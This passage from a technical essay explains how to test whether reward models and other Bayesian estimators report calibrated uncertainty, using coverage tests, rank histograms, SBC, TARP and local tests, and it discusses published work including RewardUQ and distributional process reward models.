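However, a method that ignores the data and always reports the prior has perfect coverage, so Hermans and colleagues recommend also measuring how much a posterior adds to the prior. Delaunoy and colleagues modified one of the reusable networks to make it less confident. The modified network was conservative on every problem they tried, but it gave the true values a lower posterior density than the original did until the number of simulations was large. They describe the choice between the two as a trade-off that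 depends on the use.

For a monitor, that trade-off can go the other way. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 conversations a day, of which 20 are harmful, and estimates how suspicious each one is. The estimates have a mean of 0 for harmless conversations and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The monitor also reports the uncertainty in each estimate as a standard deviation, which should be 0.3. It flags a conversation when the upper end of the estimate's central 90% interval is above 3. Reviewers can read 100 flagged conversations a day, chosen at random if more are flagged.

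| Reported standard deviation | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmful conversations that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (overconfident) | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 61 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.6 (conservative) | 220 | 17 | 7 |

The conservative monitor flags 17 of the 20 harmful conversations, so it would be the best of the three if there were unlimited reviewers. When there is room for only 100 reviews, it is the worst, because reviewers spend most of their time on its additional false alarms. The physicist's argument holds only if failing to exclude something does little harm, which is no longer true once the queue is full.

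The result also depends on how reviewers use the queue. If they ignore the flags and read the 100 conversations with the highest estimates, they find about 15 harmful ones, whatever standard deviation the monitor reports. Preferring conservative intervals therefore makes most sense for a monitor when reviewers have spare time, or when missing a single case would be far worse than hours of wasted reading. Otherwise, the developer should aim for calibrated intervals and set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is.

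### RewardUQ's bound error

No published study appears to have measured how often a language-model reward model's intervals contain the true reward, apart from toy simulations. *RewardUQ* comes close, with a test of upper and lower bounds. It compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of 8 adapters
- dropout, which computes the reward 20 times with different random parts of the embedding switched off
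- the Bayesian last layer

The training data were three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and the language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The evaluation used RewardBench, a set of response pairs with one label each. No method was consistently the best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model.

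*RewardUQ* examines two models in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For both, the ECE was below 0.1 and the bound error was below 0.01. Across all the experiments, the ECE was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, though the bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on a 32-billion-parameter model. The developers had chosen the training settings partly for a low bound error on validation data.

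The bounds are the reward plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard deviation, with no stated coverage level. The multiple is 2 for the small networks and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. If the reward's posterior were normal and correct, bounds 2 standard deviations either side would contain the truth 95% of the time, and bounds 0.5 either side would contain it 38% of the time. A coverage test would therefore need a different target for the Bayesian layer than for the other two methods.

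For its grouped comparison of bounds with label frequencies, *RewardUQ* instead computes

bound error = Σ (n_b/N) × max(l_b − y_b, 0)

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total, l_b is the group's average lower bound on the preference probability, and y_b is how often the label agrees. If the average lower bound is 85% and the observed frequency is 80%, the group has an error of 5 points. If the average lower bound is 60%, it has no error, and a lower bound of 1% would do equally well. A model that reported a range of 1% to 99% for every pair would therefore normally have a bound error of zero. *RewardUQ* has a separate ranking score that penalises such a model, because it rewards correct predictions only when the intervals for the two responses don't overlap.

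Very narrow bounds can also have a low bound error. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, so each overestimate for A is matched by an equal underestimate for B. If the bounds had zero width, the bound error would be exactly half the ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.08 and zero-width bounds would have a bound error of 0.04, so a bound error near the top of the reported range is not evidence that the intervals help.

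Averaging within groups hides individual misses too. Suppose the lower bound is 60% for 100 pairs, and the true preference probability is 90% for half of them and 40% for the other half. The observed frequency is about 65%, so the bound error is zero, although the true probability is below the bound for 50 pairs.

### Distributional process reward models

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) comes closer to a rank test. It adds a small network to an existing process reward model. The network takes the model's internal representation of a partial solution and returns any requested quantile of the chance of success. If the 10% quantile is 0.3, for example, the network gives a 10% probability that the chance is 0.3 or lower. The design guarantees that the quantiles never decrease as the requested level rises. They can decrease in quantile regression,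 the earlier method the paper uses for comparison. Each training label is the share of correct answers among 8 completions of a partial solution.

During training, Ma and colleagues compute a quantile calibration curve, which shows how often the observed share y is at or below the predicted quantile Q(β) for each level β. For a continuous outcome, this happens exactly when the PIT is at most β, so the curve contains the same information as a cumulative plot of ranks. They use the curve only to choose a version of the network, keeping the one with the smallest area between the curve and the diagonal, and don't report it as a result.

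The share of 8 completions that succeed can take only nine values, which can distort the curve. Suppose a weak language model fails all 8 completions for 90% of partial solutions, and nothing distinguishes these solutions in advance. The correct quantile is then 0 at every level up to 90%. The observed share is at or below 0 in 90% of cases, so the curve is at 90% even at the 10% level, and the area between the curve and the diagonal is at least 0.4 even for a perfect network. Breaking ties at random, as in the randomised PIT, would solve this.

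The noise in the shares also affects what the quantiles mean. Even if every partial solution had a true chance of exactly 0.5, the shares would still vary, and a network that fitted them perfectly would output spread-out quantiles that look like uncertainty about that chance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the limited number of completions adds noise to their training targets.

The published results are averages of measures other than coverage. When the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored solutions by six language models, the new method reduced the average ECE on MATH500 from 0.28 to 0.09. MATH500 is a set of school competition problems, and some of the questions were in the training data. On harder problems from the AIME competition, which were not in the training data, the average ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.32, which still leaves the probabilities far from calibrated. With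 another process reward model, Math-Shepherd, the average ECE on AIME rose from 0.35 to 0.47.

The quantile loss is the only reported measure that uses the whole distribution. If the observed share is above the predicted quantile for level β by an amount d, the loss is β × d, and if it is below by d, the loss is (1 − β) × d. On AIME, with the Qwen scorer, the average loss was 0.13 for the new method and 0.20 for quantile regression. A lower loss is a good sign because the correct quantiles minimise it on average. But the loss also falls when a model gets better at distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, so it can fall even if coverage gets worse. Ma and colleagues could check whether coverage declined by plotting their calibration curve for the AIME problems, using the completions they already have.

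## Reading the plots and deciding whether the test failed

If the reported posteriors are correct, the rank histogram is flat apart from chance variation. For example, if a tester runs the toy model of a reward margin 1,000 times and sorts the ranks into 20 bars, each bar should hold about 50 cases. Talts and colleagues add a grey band that contains a bar's height 99% of the time when the posterior is correct. In this example, the band runs from roughly 33 to 68 cases. Bars outside the band suggest an error, and their pattern helps to identify it.

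### What each shape means

If the reported standard deviation is half the correct one, the true margin often lies above or below nearly all the draws. The histogram is then U-shaped, with about 205 cases in each end bar and 25 in each of the middle bars. If the reported standard deviation is double the correct one, the true margin usually lies near the centre of the draws. The histogram then has a hump, with about 99 cases in each of the two middle bars and almost none at the ends.

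A sloped histogram means the model is biased. It slopes down when the model's estimates are too high and up when they are too low. For example, if the model overstates every margin by half a standard deviation, most draws lie above the true value. The rank is the number of draws below the true value, so low ranks are too common, with about 126 cases in the lowest bar and about 16 in the highest. Counting the draws above the true value instead reverses the slope, but U-shaped and hump-shaped histograms keep their shape.

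A U shape can also come from correlated draws, so the sampler is worth checking first. Opposite biases can produce a U too when their cases are pooled. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, so that its margin is one standard deviation too high when A is longer and one too low when B is longer. Even if the reported standard deviations match the remaining error, the pooled histogram has about 132 cases in each end bar and 30 in each middle bar. Widening every interval would flatten the histogram but leave the preference for length in place. Separate histograms for the two groups would slope in opposite directions.

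### The same errors on other plots

A coverage curve plots observed coverage against the stated level. A cumulative rank plot shows the share of cases whose rank, divided by the number of draws, is at or below each value from 0 to 1. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal on both plots and on a TARP plot, but a given error bends the three curves differently. The TARP figures below assume reference points that are far away and fall equally often on either side.

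| Reported posterior | Central coverage at the 90% level | Cumulative rank plot at 10% and 90% | TARP coverage at the 10% and 90% levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 10%, 90% | 10%, 90% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 59% | 26%, 74% | 26%, 74% |
| Double the correct standard deviation | 99.9% | 0.5%, 99.5% | 0.5%, 99.5% |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | 86% | 22%, 96% | 13%, 87% |

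Overconfidence puts the whole coverage curve below the diagonal. On a cumulative rank plot, it puts the left half of the curve above the diagonal and the right half below. A cumulative rank curve that stays above the diagonal means the estimates are too high. The TARP curve for a biased model looks like mild overconfidence, because the bias shifts the curve in opposite directions for reference points on opposite sides of the true values. If every reference point lay far below the true values, the TARP plot would be identical to the cumulative rank plot and would show the bias.

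Bias and incorrect width can also look the same on a coverage curve. The biased model in the table has 86% coverage at the 90% level and 45% at the 50% level, and so does a model with the right mean and a standard deviation 11% too small.

Coverage can look correct even when the ranks are wrong. Suppose the biased model also reports a standard deviation 12% too large. Its central coverage is then within half a percentage point of the stated level at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%. But the lowest bar of the rank histogram holds about 90 cases and the highest about 10, so the model fails a rank test. This shows up only if the order of each pair reflects a property of the responses, for example if A is always the longer one. If the order is random, the two end bars each hold about 50 cases and the histogram also looks flat.

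Uluutku, Rathod and colleagues (2026), in *Voxel-Wise Bayesian Estimation for Multi-Population Positronium Lifetime Imaging*, found a similar pattern in simulated medical scans. They estimated a slow and a fast decay rate at each point in a 3D image. For the slow rate, intervals extending two standard deviations either side of the estimate contained the true value at 93.8% to 98.1% of points, close to the 95% expected for a normal distribution. But the estimates were systematically too high where the true rate was lowest and too low where it was high. For the fast rate, coverage was only 69.1%, which they attribute to a small downward bias combined with narrow intervals. They didn't make rank plots, which could have shown the direction of both errors.

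### Published papers that reverse the readings

An appendix to *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* states that a U shape means the posterior is too wide and a hump means it is too narrow. The paper counts ranks the same way as Talts and colleagues, so both readings are backwards. A developer who saw a U shape and followed the appendix would narrow intervals that were already too narrow. In the toy model, halving the standard deviation a second time would reduce the coverage of the 90% intervals from 59% to 32%.

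In a cumulative rank plot, a curve that stays above the diagonal means that the estimates are too high. Nautiyal, Hellander and Singh (2025), in *ConDiSim*, misread this plot when they write that curves above the diagonal indicate overconfidence and curves below it underconfidence. Their rule is also wrong for a coverage curve, where a curve above the diagonal means underconfidence.

It is just as easy to read a slope backwards. In a figure caption in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) interpret too few small values as a positive bias in the estimates. But their formula computes the share of draws at or below the true value, so too few small values mean that the estimates are too low. Even Talts and colleagues mistakenly write that overly wide posteriors push ranks "towards the extremes", though their figure correctly shows a hump.

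The safest precaution is to test the plotting code on a known error. A tester can halve the standard deviation in the toy model and keep the resulting plot next to the real one.

### How many cases the test needs

With n independent cases, an estimate of 90% coverage has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and about 1 point for 1,000. Small errors therefore take many more cases to detect than large ones. If the true coverage is 85%, a tester needs about 300 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall at the usual 5% significance level. If it is 88%, the tester needs about 1,850.

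Having too few test cases mainly makes calibration errors harder to detect. *Flow Matching Calibration* reports uneven ranks for every method on its wind tunnel task and suggests that the number of test cases or draws may have been too small. Fewer cases make the bars noisier but also widen the band, so a shortage of cases can't by itself explain bars far outside the band.

A few bars can fall slightly outside the band by chance. If the posterior is perfect, the paper's band contains each bar 95% of the time, so with 20 bars, one will fall outside on average. With the 99% band that Talts and colleagues use, a correct program still has at least one bar outside in roughly one test out of six.

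### Chi-squared tests and simultaneous bands

A chi-squared test checks the whole histogram at once. For each bar, the tester squares the difference between the count and the expected 50, and divides by 50. The tester then adds up these values across all the bars. With 20 bars, a total above 30.1 is significant at the 5% level. When the reported standard deviation is half the correct one, each end bar contributes about 480.

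The test ignores the order of the bars, which makes it weak against gentle slopes. Suppose the ten lowest bars hold 55 cases each and the ten highest hold 45. The test's total is only 10, so the histogram passes. A cumulative plot adds up the small differences, so by the middle it has reached 550 cases instead of 500. If the posterior were correct, the plot would have only a 5% chance of straying more than 43 cases from the diagonal anywhere along its length. The 50-case gap is therefore evidence of a slope.

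The figure of 43 comes from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and defines a simultaneous band, which contains the whole curve 95% of the time when the posterior is correct. A band calculated separately for each point would be narrower, about 31 cases either side at the middle, but the curve for a correct posterior would leave it somewhere far more than 5% of the time. Bürkner and colleagues plot the difference between the curve and the diagonal, which makes small deviations easier to see, with 95% bands that they credit to a 2022 paper by Säilynoja and others. A curve that leaves a simultaneous band at any point is enough to reject the posterior at the chosen level. Nautiyal and colleagues call one result well calibrated because most of the ranks fall within 90% bands, which is too lenient if the bands are simultaneous.

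The chi-squared test is better at detecting an isolated spike. If one middle bar holds 90 cases and the rest hold about 48 each, the chi-squared total is 33.7 and the result counts as a failure, while the cumulative curve stays within about 21 cases of the diagonal. Rounded scores or mishandled ties could cause such a spike. For a reward model, a gradual error in bias or width seems more likely, so the cumulative plot is the better default. The tester should choose one test before seeing the results, because running both and reporting whichever fails raises the false alarm rate.

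### Testing many quantities

A developer may want to test 20 margins, or one margin in each of 20 subject areas. If all 20 posteriors are correct and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each test here. The correction stays valid when the tests are correlated, as they are when the same reward model produces every margin, but it is then stricter than necessary.

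The correction raises the threshold for failure slowly as the number of quantities grows. With 1,000 cases for each quantity, a single test of 90% coverage fails when the observed coverage is off by about 1.9 percentage points. The threshold rises to 2.9 points with 20 quantities and 3.8 with 1,000. Still, a tester who can name the few margins that matter most should test those first, then use the others to look for problems to confirm on new data.

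### Pairs that share a prompt or an annotator

All these calculations assume independent cases. Preference datasets often contain several pairs for the same prompt, and a reward model that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. If each prompt has m pairs and the correlation between misses on the same prompt is ρ, then n pairs are worth only

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 pairs from 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 270. The standard error of the coverage estimate is then 1.8 points instead of 0.95. An observed coverage of 87.5% would look like clear overconfidence if the pairs were independent, but it is within the normal range of chance here.

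The same problem occurs in cosmology. Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, used sets of 405 maps, each set made from only 27 simulations. They acknowledge that maps from the same simulation are not strictly independent. In the worst case, each set would provide only as much information as 27 independent maps.

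A tester can allow for shared prompts by resampling whole prompts:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every pair that belongs to each prompt drawn.
3. Recompute the coverage.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

The same resamples give a band for the cumulative rank plot. For each resample, the tester records the largest gap between its curve and the original curve. The posterior fails at the 5% level if the largest gap between the original curve and the diagonal exceeds 95% of the recorded gaps.

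When each annotator has labelled many prompts, the tester should repeat the procedure with annotators as the unit and use at least the larger of the two standard errors. Neither version works well with only a few prompts or annotators. Resampling can't reveal variation that the data don't contain. Uluutku and colleagues computed coverage over many points in a single simulated scan, and warn against treating the result as the coverage over repeated scans. Similarly, testing one trained reward model on many prompts doesn't show how well calibrated a model from a second training run would be.

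### When an error is large enough to matter

With enough cases, even a trivial error becomes statistically significant, so the tester also needs to measure how large the error is. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues use the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal, an area that can range from 0 to 0.5. They trained a network on maps from one set of simulations and tested it on maps from others that model galaxy physics differently. As the maps included finer detail, the area rose from less than 0.05 to about 0.1 for maps of all matter, and to between 0.15 and 0.25 for maps of gas.

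For comparison, halving the standard deviation in the toy model gives an area of 0.20. Doubling it gives the same area, so the tester should also report which side of the diagonal the curve is on. Like ECE, the area is above zero by chance even for a calibrated model. It is about 0.01 with 1,000 independent cases and 0.03 with 100.

Whether a calibration error matters depends on the decision it affects. In the earlier example, the cautious reward (the mean minus the variance) was 1.0 for the riskier response and 1.66 for the safer one, so the safer one won. Suppose a test with 100,000 independent cases finds that the model's 90% intervals contain the truth 89% of the time. The shortfall is more than ten standard errors, so it is certainly real. But it corresponds to reported standard deviations that are only 3% too small, which would raise the riskier response's score to about 1.05, and the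 safer response would still win. The riskier response would win only if the reported standard deviations were at least 44% too small, and the 90% intervals would then contain the truth at most 64% of the time.

A small test can miss serious overconfidence. If 16 of 20 90% intervals contain the truth, the observed coverage is not significantly different from 90%. But the 95% confidence interval for the coverage runs from 56% to 94%, so the model could still be overconfident enough to choose the wrong response.

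Other choices will be closer than this one. To count how many would change, the developer can rescale the standard deviations by the factor estimated from the test and rerun the selection on a sample of real prompts. That count can help the developer set a tolerance for future tests, such as coverage between 85% and 95% for 90% intervals. The model then passes only if the whole confidence interval for its coverage lies inside that range. With 100 independent cases, a 90% confidence interval extends almost 5 points on either side, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually fail. With 1,000 cases, it extends 1.6 points, and a calibrated model would almost always pass.

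## How a wrong model can pass these tests

A reward model can meet a tolerance such as 85% to 95% coverage and still output the wrong distribution for every pair of responses. Coverage and rank tests average over many cases, so they can miss errors that cancel in the average. They also can't detect a false assumption built into both the simulator and the model. Statisticians have remedies for most of these failures.

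### Ignoring the input

In the toy model of a reward margin, the correct posterior for a noisy reading y is N(y/2, 1/2). Suppose that a bug makes the program discard the reading and report the prior, N(0, 1), every time. Its 90% highest-density region is then always −1.645 to 1.645. The true margins come from the same prior, so 90% of them fall inside. Lemos and colleagues give the general derivation. If the region R of level c is the same for all data, then

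expected coverage = average of 1[θ* is in R] = probability of R under the prior = c

The last step follows from the definition of a region of level c. Similarly, the ranks are uniform because the true margin and the program's draws all come from the same distribution.

A model that ignores only part of its input can pass too. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) proves that the PIT is uniform whenever a model outputs the correct distribution given some summary of the input, however much the summary leaves out. A reward model could use only the lengths of the two responses and output the correct distribution of margins for each pair of lengths. It would pass with any number of test cases, although it couldn't distinguish a good long answer from a bad one. Modrák and colleagues prove a similar result for the data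 used in fitting. If a loading bug drops half the comparisons and the program computes the correct posterior for the rest, the ranks of every margin are still uniform.

Many other wrong posteriors pass. In a problem with eight unknowns, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, show that a posterior with a biased mean has correct highest-density coverage if its variance is inflated by the right amount. For the toy model, the equivalent is a program that reports a mean of wy and a variance of 1/2 + 2(1/2 − w)², for any number w:

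| w | Reported posterior | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | N(0, 1) | Ignores the reading |
| 0.25 | N(0.25y, 0.625) | Gives the reading half its proper weight |
| 0.5 | N(0.5y, 0.5) | Computes the correct posterior |
| 1 | N(y, 1) | Ignores the prior |

All four programs have uniform ranks for the margin and correct coverage at every level.

### Ranking quantities that depend on the data

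Several papers state that SBC can never detect a program that returns the prior. Modrák and colleagues show that this is true only if the ranked quantity depends on the parameters alone. This is why they recommend ranking the likelihood, which depends on the data as well. For a reward head, the tester does this after each refit:

1. Compute the log-likelihood of the simulated labels under the true weights, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that those weights give to the labels.
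2. Compute the same sum under each posterior draw.
3. Count the draws with a lower log-likelihood than the true weights.

In the toy model, a margin has a high likelihood if it is close to the reading. The true margin produced the reading, so it is usually closer to the reading than a draw from the prior is. If the program ignores the reading, the true margin has a higher likelihood than 70% of the draws on average, instead of 50%. Twenty simulations would usually reveal this. Modrák and colleagues saw large discrepancies after a handful of simulations in a similar problem with two unknown means and three observations.

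Smaller omissions are harder to detect. When the program ignored one of three observations, it took about 20 simulations to detect the error reliably. When it ignored one of 20 observations, the discrepancy in the joint likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations, but ranking the likelihood of the missing observation alone exposed the error fairly quickly. Someone testing a reward model could therefore rank the likelihood separately for each file or source of comparisons, since a bug in data loading is likely to affect a whole file.

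Ranking the likelihood can also miss an error completely. If the toy program ignores the prior and reports N(y, 1), its draws are typically as far from the reading as the true margin is, so the likelihood ranks are uniform. Ranking the prior density works here, because the true margin has a higher prior density than 70% of the draws. Similarly, Modrák and colleagues found that the log prior density exposed the bug in their program with the wrong exponent as quickly as any single parameter did, whereas the likelihood was slow to reveal it. They also prove that the correct posterior density divided by the reported one would expose any error, but computing this ratio requires the correct posterior.

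TARP, which counts the draws that lie closer to a reference point than the true value does, has the same weakness if the reference points don't depend on the input. The region around each reference point is then the same whatever the data for a program that returns the prior, so the derivation above applies again. Lemos and colleagues showed this with 500 simulations of a problem with one unknown and 50 precise observations. The prior passed when they chose reference points at random, but failed when they set each one to the first observation plus a random number between 0 and 1. In the toy model, a tester could place the reference point at the reading. On average, only 30% of the prior's draws would then be closer to it than the true margin, which is the likelihood test with the ranking reversed.

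Testing a finished reward model on new text is harder because nobody can write down the likelihood of a prompt and two responses. But the tester can use any quantity that combines the margin with the input. In the toy model, the tester could use the margin with its sign reversed whenever the reading is negative. The true value of this quantity exceeds 67% of the draws if the program ignores the reading and 33% if it ignores the prior, so it exposes both errors. For text, the tester could replace the sign of the reading with a guess at which response is better. The guess can come from a much smaller reward model, because it only has to be right more often than chance.

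### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose half the test pairs are about code and half are casual conversation. The model's 90% intervals contain the true margin for 81% of the coding pairs and 99% of the conversational pairs. Average coverage is exactly 90%, so the model passes the test, but its reported standard deviations are 20% too small for code and 57% too large for conversation. A developer who used the model to train a coding agent would be using an overconfident reward model.

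Checking other levels would reveal the error in this case. At the 50% level, coverage is 41% for code and 71% for conversation. The average is 56%, which is well outside the range of chance for 1,000 independent cases. Other errors cancel at every level. If the toy program returns the prior, the ranks average 67% of their maximum when the reading is positive and 33% when it is negative, but the pooled histogram is flat. Modrák and colleagues prove that a quantity with a wrong posterior can pass SBC only if some subset of the data has uneven ranks and the rest compensates for it, as in this example.

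Testing each group separately can catch this, but errors are harder to detect in small groups. With 500 coding pairs, 81% coverage is 9 points below the stated 90% and the standard error is 1.3 points, so the tester would almost certainly notice. If the tester instead divides the same 1,000 pairs into 20 subjects of 50 pairs each and applies a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, a subject fails for overconfidence only if at least 13 of its 50 intervals miss. A subject with a true coverage of 81% would fail only 14% of the time. Modrák and colleagues consider such splitting generally impractical unless the tester cares about only one part of the data.

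When two groups have opposite biases, reversing the ranks in one of them makes the errors add up instead of cancelling. If a model overrates long answers, for example, the tester can reverse the ranks for pairs in which B is longer. This uses every case and requires only one test, but the tester has to suspect the right bias in advance.

Remy and colleagues avoid that requirement by varying TARP's reference points at random. They first show that making the reference points depend on the input isn't enough. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the regions that should contain the truth 50% of the time contain it 70% of the time for one input and 30% for the other. The average is still 50%, so the test misses the error. A second way of placing the reference points gives 60% and 40%, which also average 50%. But if the tester uses the first placement for the first input and the second placement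 for the second input, the average is (70% + 40%)/2, or 55%, which reveals the error.

Their method splits the inputs at random many times and places the reference points differently on each side of the split. It measures the error for each split before averaging, because pooling the coverage first would let errors cancel again. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average error is zero only if the posterior is exact. They use it to train models for scientific imaging, but a tester could compute the same number for a trained model.

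### Local coverage tests

A regression can look for the badly calibrated inputs, so the tester doesn't have to name the groups. Zhao and colleagues propose the following test:

1. For each test case, compute the PIT and record whether it is below a chosen level, such as 5%.
2. Train a regression model to predict this yes-or-no record from the input. For a reward model, the input could be the embeddings of the two responses.
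3. Compare the predictions with 5%, which is the correct value for every input if the model is calibrated.
4. Repeat for other levels, and average the squared differences at each input of interest.
5. Replace the PIT values with random numbers between 0 and 1 and train the regression again. Repeat this many times to find out how large the differences would be by chance.

In the example with code and conversation, the regression should estimate that the PIT is below 5% for 9.5% of coding pairs and 0.5% of conversations. It can also estimate the whole cumulative rank plot for a single prompt, using data from similar prompts. Zhao and colleagues advise running one overall test first and looking for the inputs responsible only if the model fails.

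*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) instead uses a classifier to test several unknowns jointly. For each simulated case, the tester pairs the data once with the true value and once with a draw from the reported posterior, then trains the classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart. If the posterior is exact, the best possible classifier gives every pair a probability of one half. If the toy program returns the prior, a reading of 2 paired with a margin of 1 should get a 70% probability of containing the true value, and a reading of 2 paired with a margin of −1 should get 4%. To test one case, the tester draws from its reported posterior and measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from one half. Shuffling the labels and retraining the classifier shows how large that distance would be by chance.

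Both methods depend on how well the second model learns. If it learns nothing, a regression predicts the average rate for every input and a classifier always outputs one half, so a badly calibrated reward model would pass either test. This is a serious risk with 1,000 test cases and embeddings of 2,048 numbers. The tester can measure it by halving the reported standard deviations for one subject and checking whether the test detects the change.

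### Posterior SBC

Another way to prevent cancellation is to test only on datasets that resemble the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with the procedure described earlier for a linear head. It draws the true values from the real data's posterior and adds each simulated dataset to the real one. Errors on datasets very different from the real one then have little effect on the result.

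Their main example has 50 groups with five observations each, much like a reward model that gives each of 50 annotators a separate adjustment. They programmed this model in two ways that are mathematically equivalent but give the sampling software posteriors of different shapes. Ordinary SBC, with 500 simulations from the prior, showed no problem with either version. They then ran posterior SBC on two datasets. One version failed on a dataset in which the groups differed greatly and observations within a group were very similar, and the other failed on a dataset with the opposite pattern. Each version was unreliable for one kind of data, but such data were too rare under the prior to affect the result of ordinary SBC.

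Ordinary SBC can also indicate a problem that doesn't appear near the real data. This happened with a model of hare and lynx populations, because the prior allowed unrealistic histories that the software couldn't fit. The problem disappeared when Säilynoja and colleagues used posterior SBC to test the model near the real records of pelts collected between 1900 and 1920. Posterior SBC was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 simulations, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250.

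Posterior SBC still needs to rank a quantity that depends on the data. A program that always returns the prior would return it both before and after the simulated data are added, so the ranks of the parameters would be uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore rank the likelihood too. The result applies only to the dataset tested, so a developer who adds new comparisons has to repeat the test.

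### The unfocused forecaster

Testing by input can also fail if the errors are unrelated to the input. Gneiting and Ranjan describe an "unfocused" forecaster who knows that an outcome will come from N(μ, 1) but tosses a coin before reporting a forecast. After heads, the forecast is an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + 1, 1). After tails, the second component is N(μ − 1, 1) instead. The PIT is exactly uniform, even though every forecast has a centre half a unit too high or too low and a variance of 1.25 instead of 1.

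The proof is short. Pick any level u, and let μ + t be the point where the cumulative probability of the heads forecast reaches u. This means that

[Φ(t) + Φ(t − 1)]/2 = u

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The tails forecast is the same mixture moved down by one unit, so it reaches u at μ + t − 1. The outcome falls below the two points with probabilities Φ(t) and Φ(t − 1). Heads and tails are equally likely, so the PIT is below u with a probability equal to the average of the two, which is u.

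A reward model with this fault would have correct coverage for central intervals at every level but could still choose the wrong response. If two responses have correct mean rewards of 2.0 and 1.4, the model will report 1.5 and 1.9 a quarter of the time. Testing by subject or with a local regression wouldn't reveal the fault, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the prompt. A real model's errors can also vary from prompt to prompt without any pattern that a regression could learn. But the ranks will be uniform only if the extra width of the forecasts matches those errors exactly, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

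Grouping the cases by the forecast itself does reveal the fault. In Gneiting and Ranjan's example, μ varies across cases as N(0, 1). When a forecast is centred on 2, μ must be either 1.5 or, less often, 2.5. The coin has therefore shifted 88% of these forecasts up, and the outcomes average only 1.62. The tester can also pool draws from all the forecasts and compare them with the outcomes. The draws have a variance of 2.5 and the outcomes a variance of 2, and 1,000 cases would show this difference clearly. This comparison needs no density or grouping, so it is easy to add to any rank test.

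### Calibrated posteriors that waste data

Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) give a more realistic example from cosmology in *Coverage is not enough*. They trained neural networks to estimate a single number that describes how far the early universe departed from a simple Gaussian pattern. This number ranged from −300 to 300 across the 800 training simulations, and they used SBC and TARP to choose the training settings. They then ran the networks on 1,000 new simulations whose true value was always 0, and compared the results with a conventional analysis based on an explicit likelihood.

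The networks' 68% intervals contained the true value 58% to 62% of the time, depending on which statistics of the simulated universe they used as data, compared with 70% to 73% for the conventional analysis. At the 95% level, coverage was 91% to 96% for the networks and 97% to 99% for the conventional analysis. Alokda and colleagues warn against treating the differences from 68% and 95% as errors in themselves, because even an exact posterior needn't have the stated coverage when the true value is fixed.

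The paper's strongest evidence comes from combining two kinds of data, the power spectrum and the bispectrum, which measure patterns among pairs and triples of points. More data should usually narrow the posterior. In the conventional analysis, the combined posterior was at least as narrow as the narrower of the two separate ones in 84% of the simulations. This happened in only 7% for the network chosen with SBC and TARP, and in 20% for a network chosen for its training loss. Both networks used the combined data badly, although the combined posteriors had passed the coverage tests.

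The conventional analysis isn't a perfect reference, because it assumes a Gaussian likelihood, which is well supported only for the power spectrum. Alokda and colleagues compared the network's combined posterior with the conventional posteriors for each kind of data and found that this assumption didn't explain the result. They describe the network as underconfident, but its combined intervals contained the truth 62% and 96% of the time, which is not noticeably more often than they should. The network may instead have ignored some of the information in the combined data and reported roughly the right uncertainty for what remained, as Zhao and colleagues' theorem allows.

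The same comparison would be easy for a reward model with a Bayesian last layer. The tester fits the model to two sets of comparisons separately, then to both together, and compares the average posterior variance of the test margins across the three fits. When truths are drawn from the prior and labels are simulated, the average variance of a correct posterior never rises with more data. In the toy model, it falls from 1/2 with one reading to 1/3 with two. If the combined fit has a larger average variance than either separate fit, at least one of the three posteriors is wrong, even if all three pass SBC.

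### When the simulated raters are unlike real ones

All the remedies that use simulated labels assume that the simulator describes real raters. Passing SBC doesn't show that real raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose annotators compare blunt answers (A) with gentle ones (B). Half of the annotators choose the blunt answer 95% of the time, and the other half choose it 5% of the time. The margin is log(0.95/0.05), or about +2.9, for the first group and −2.9 for the second. The Bradley-Terry model has only one margin for everybody, and annotators choose A half the time overall, so the fitted margin is near 0. If 100 annotators each label 20 pairs, the posterior standard deviation is about 2/√2,000, or 0.045, and four times as many labels would halve it. The posterior therefore narrows around a margin that describes none of the annotators. The model still passes SBC, because the simulated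 annotators all share one margin.

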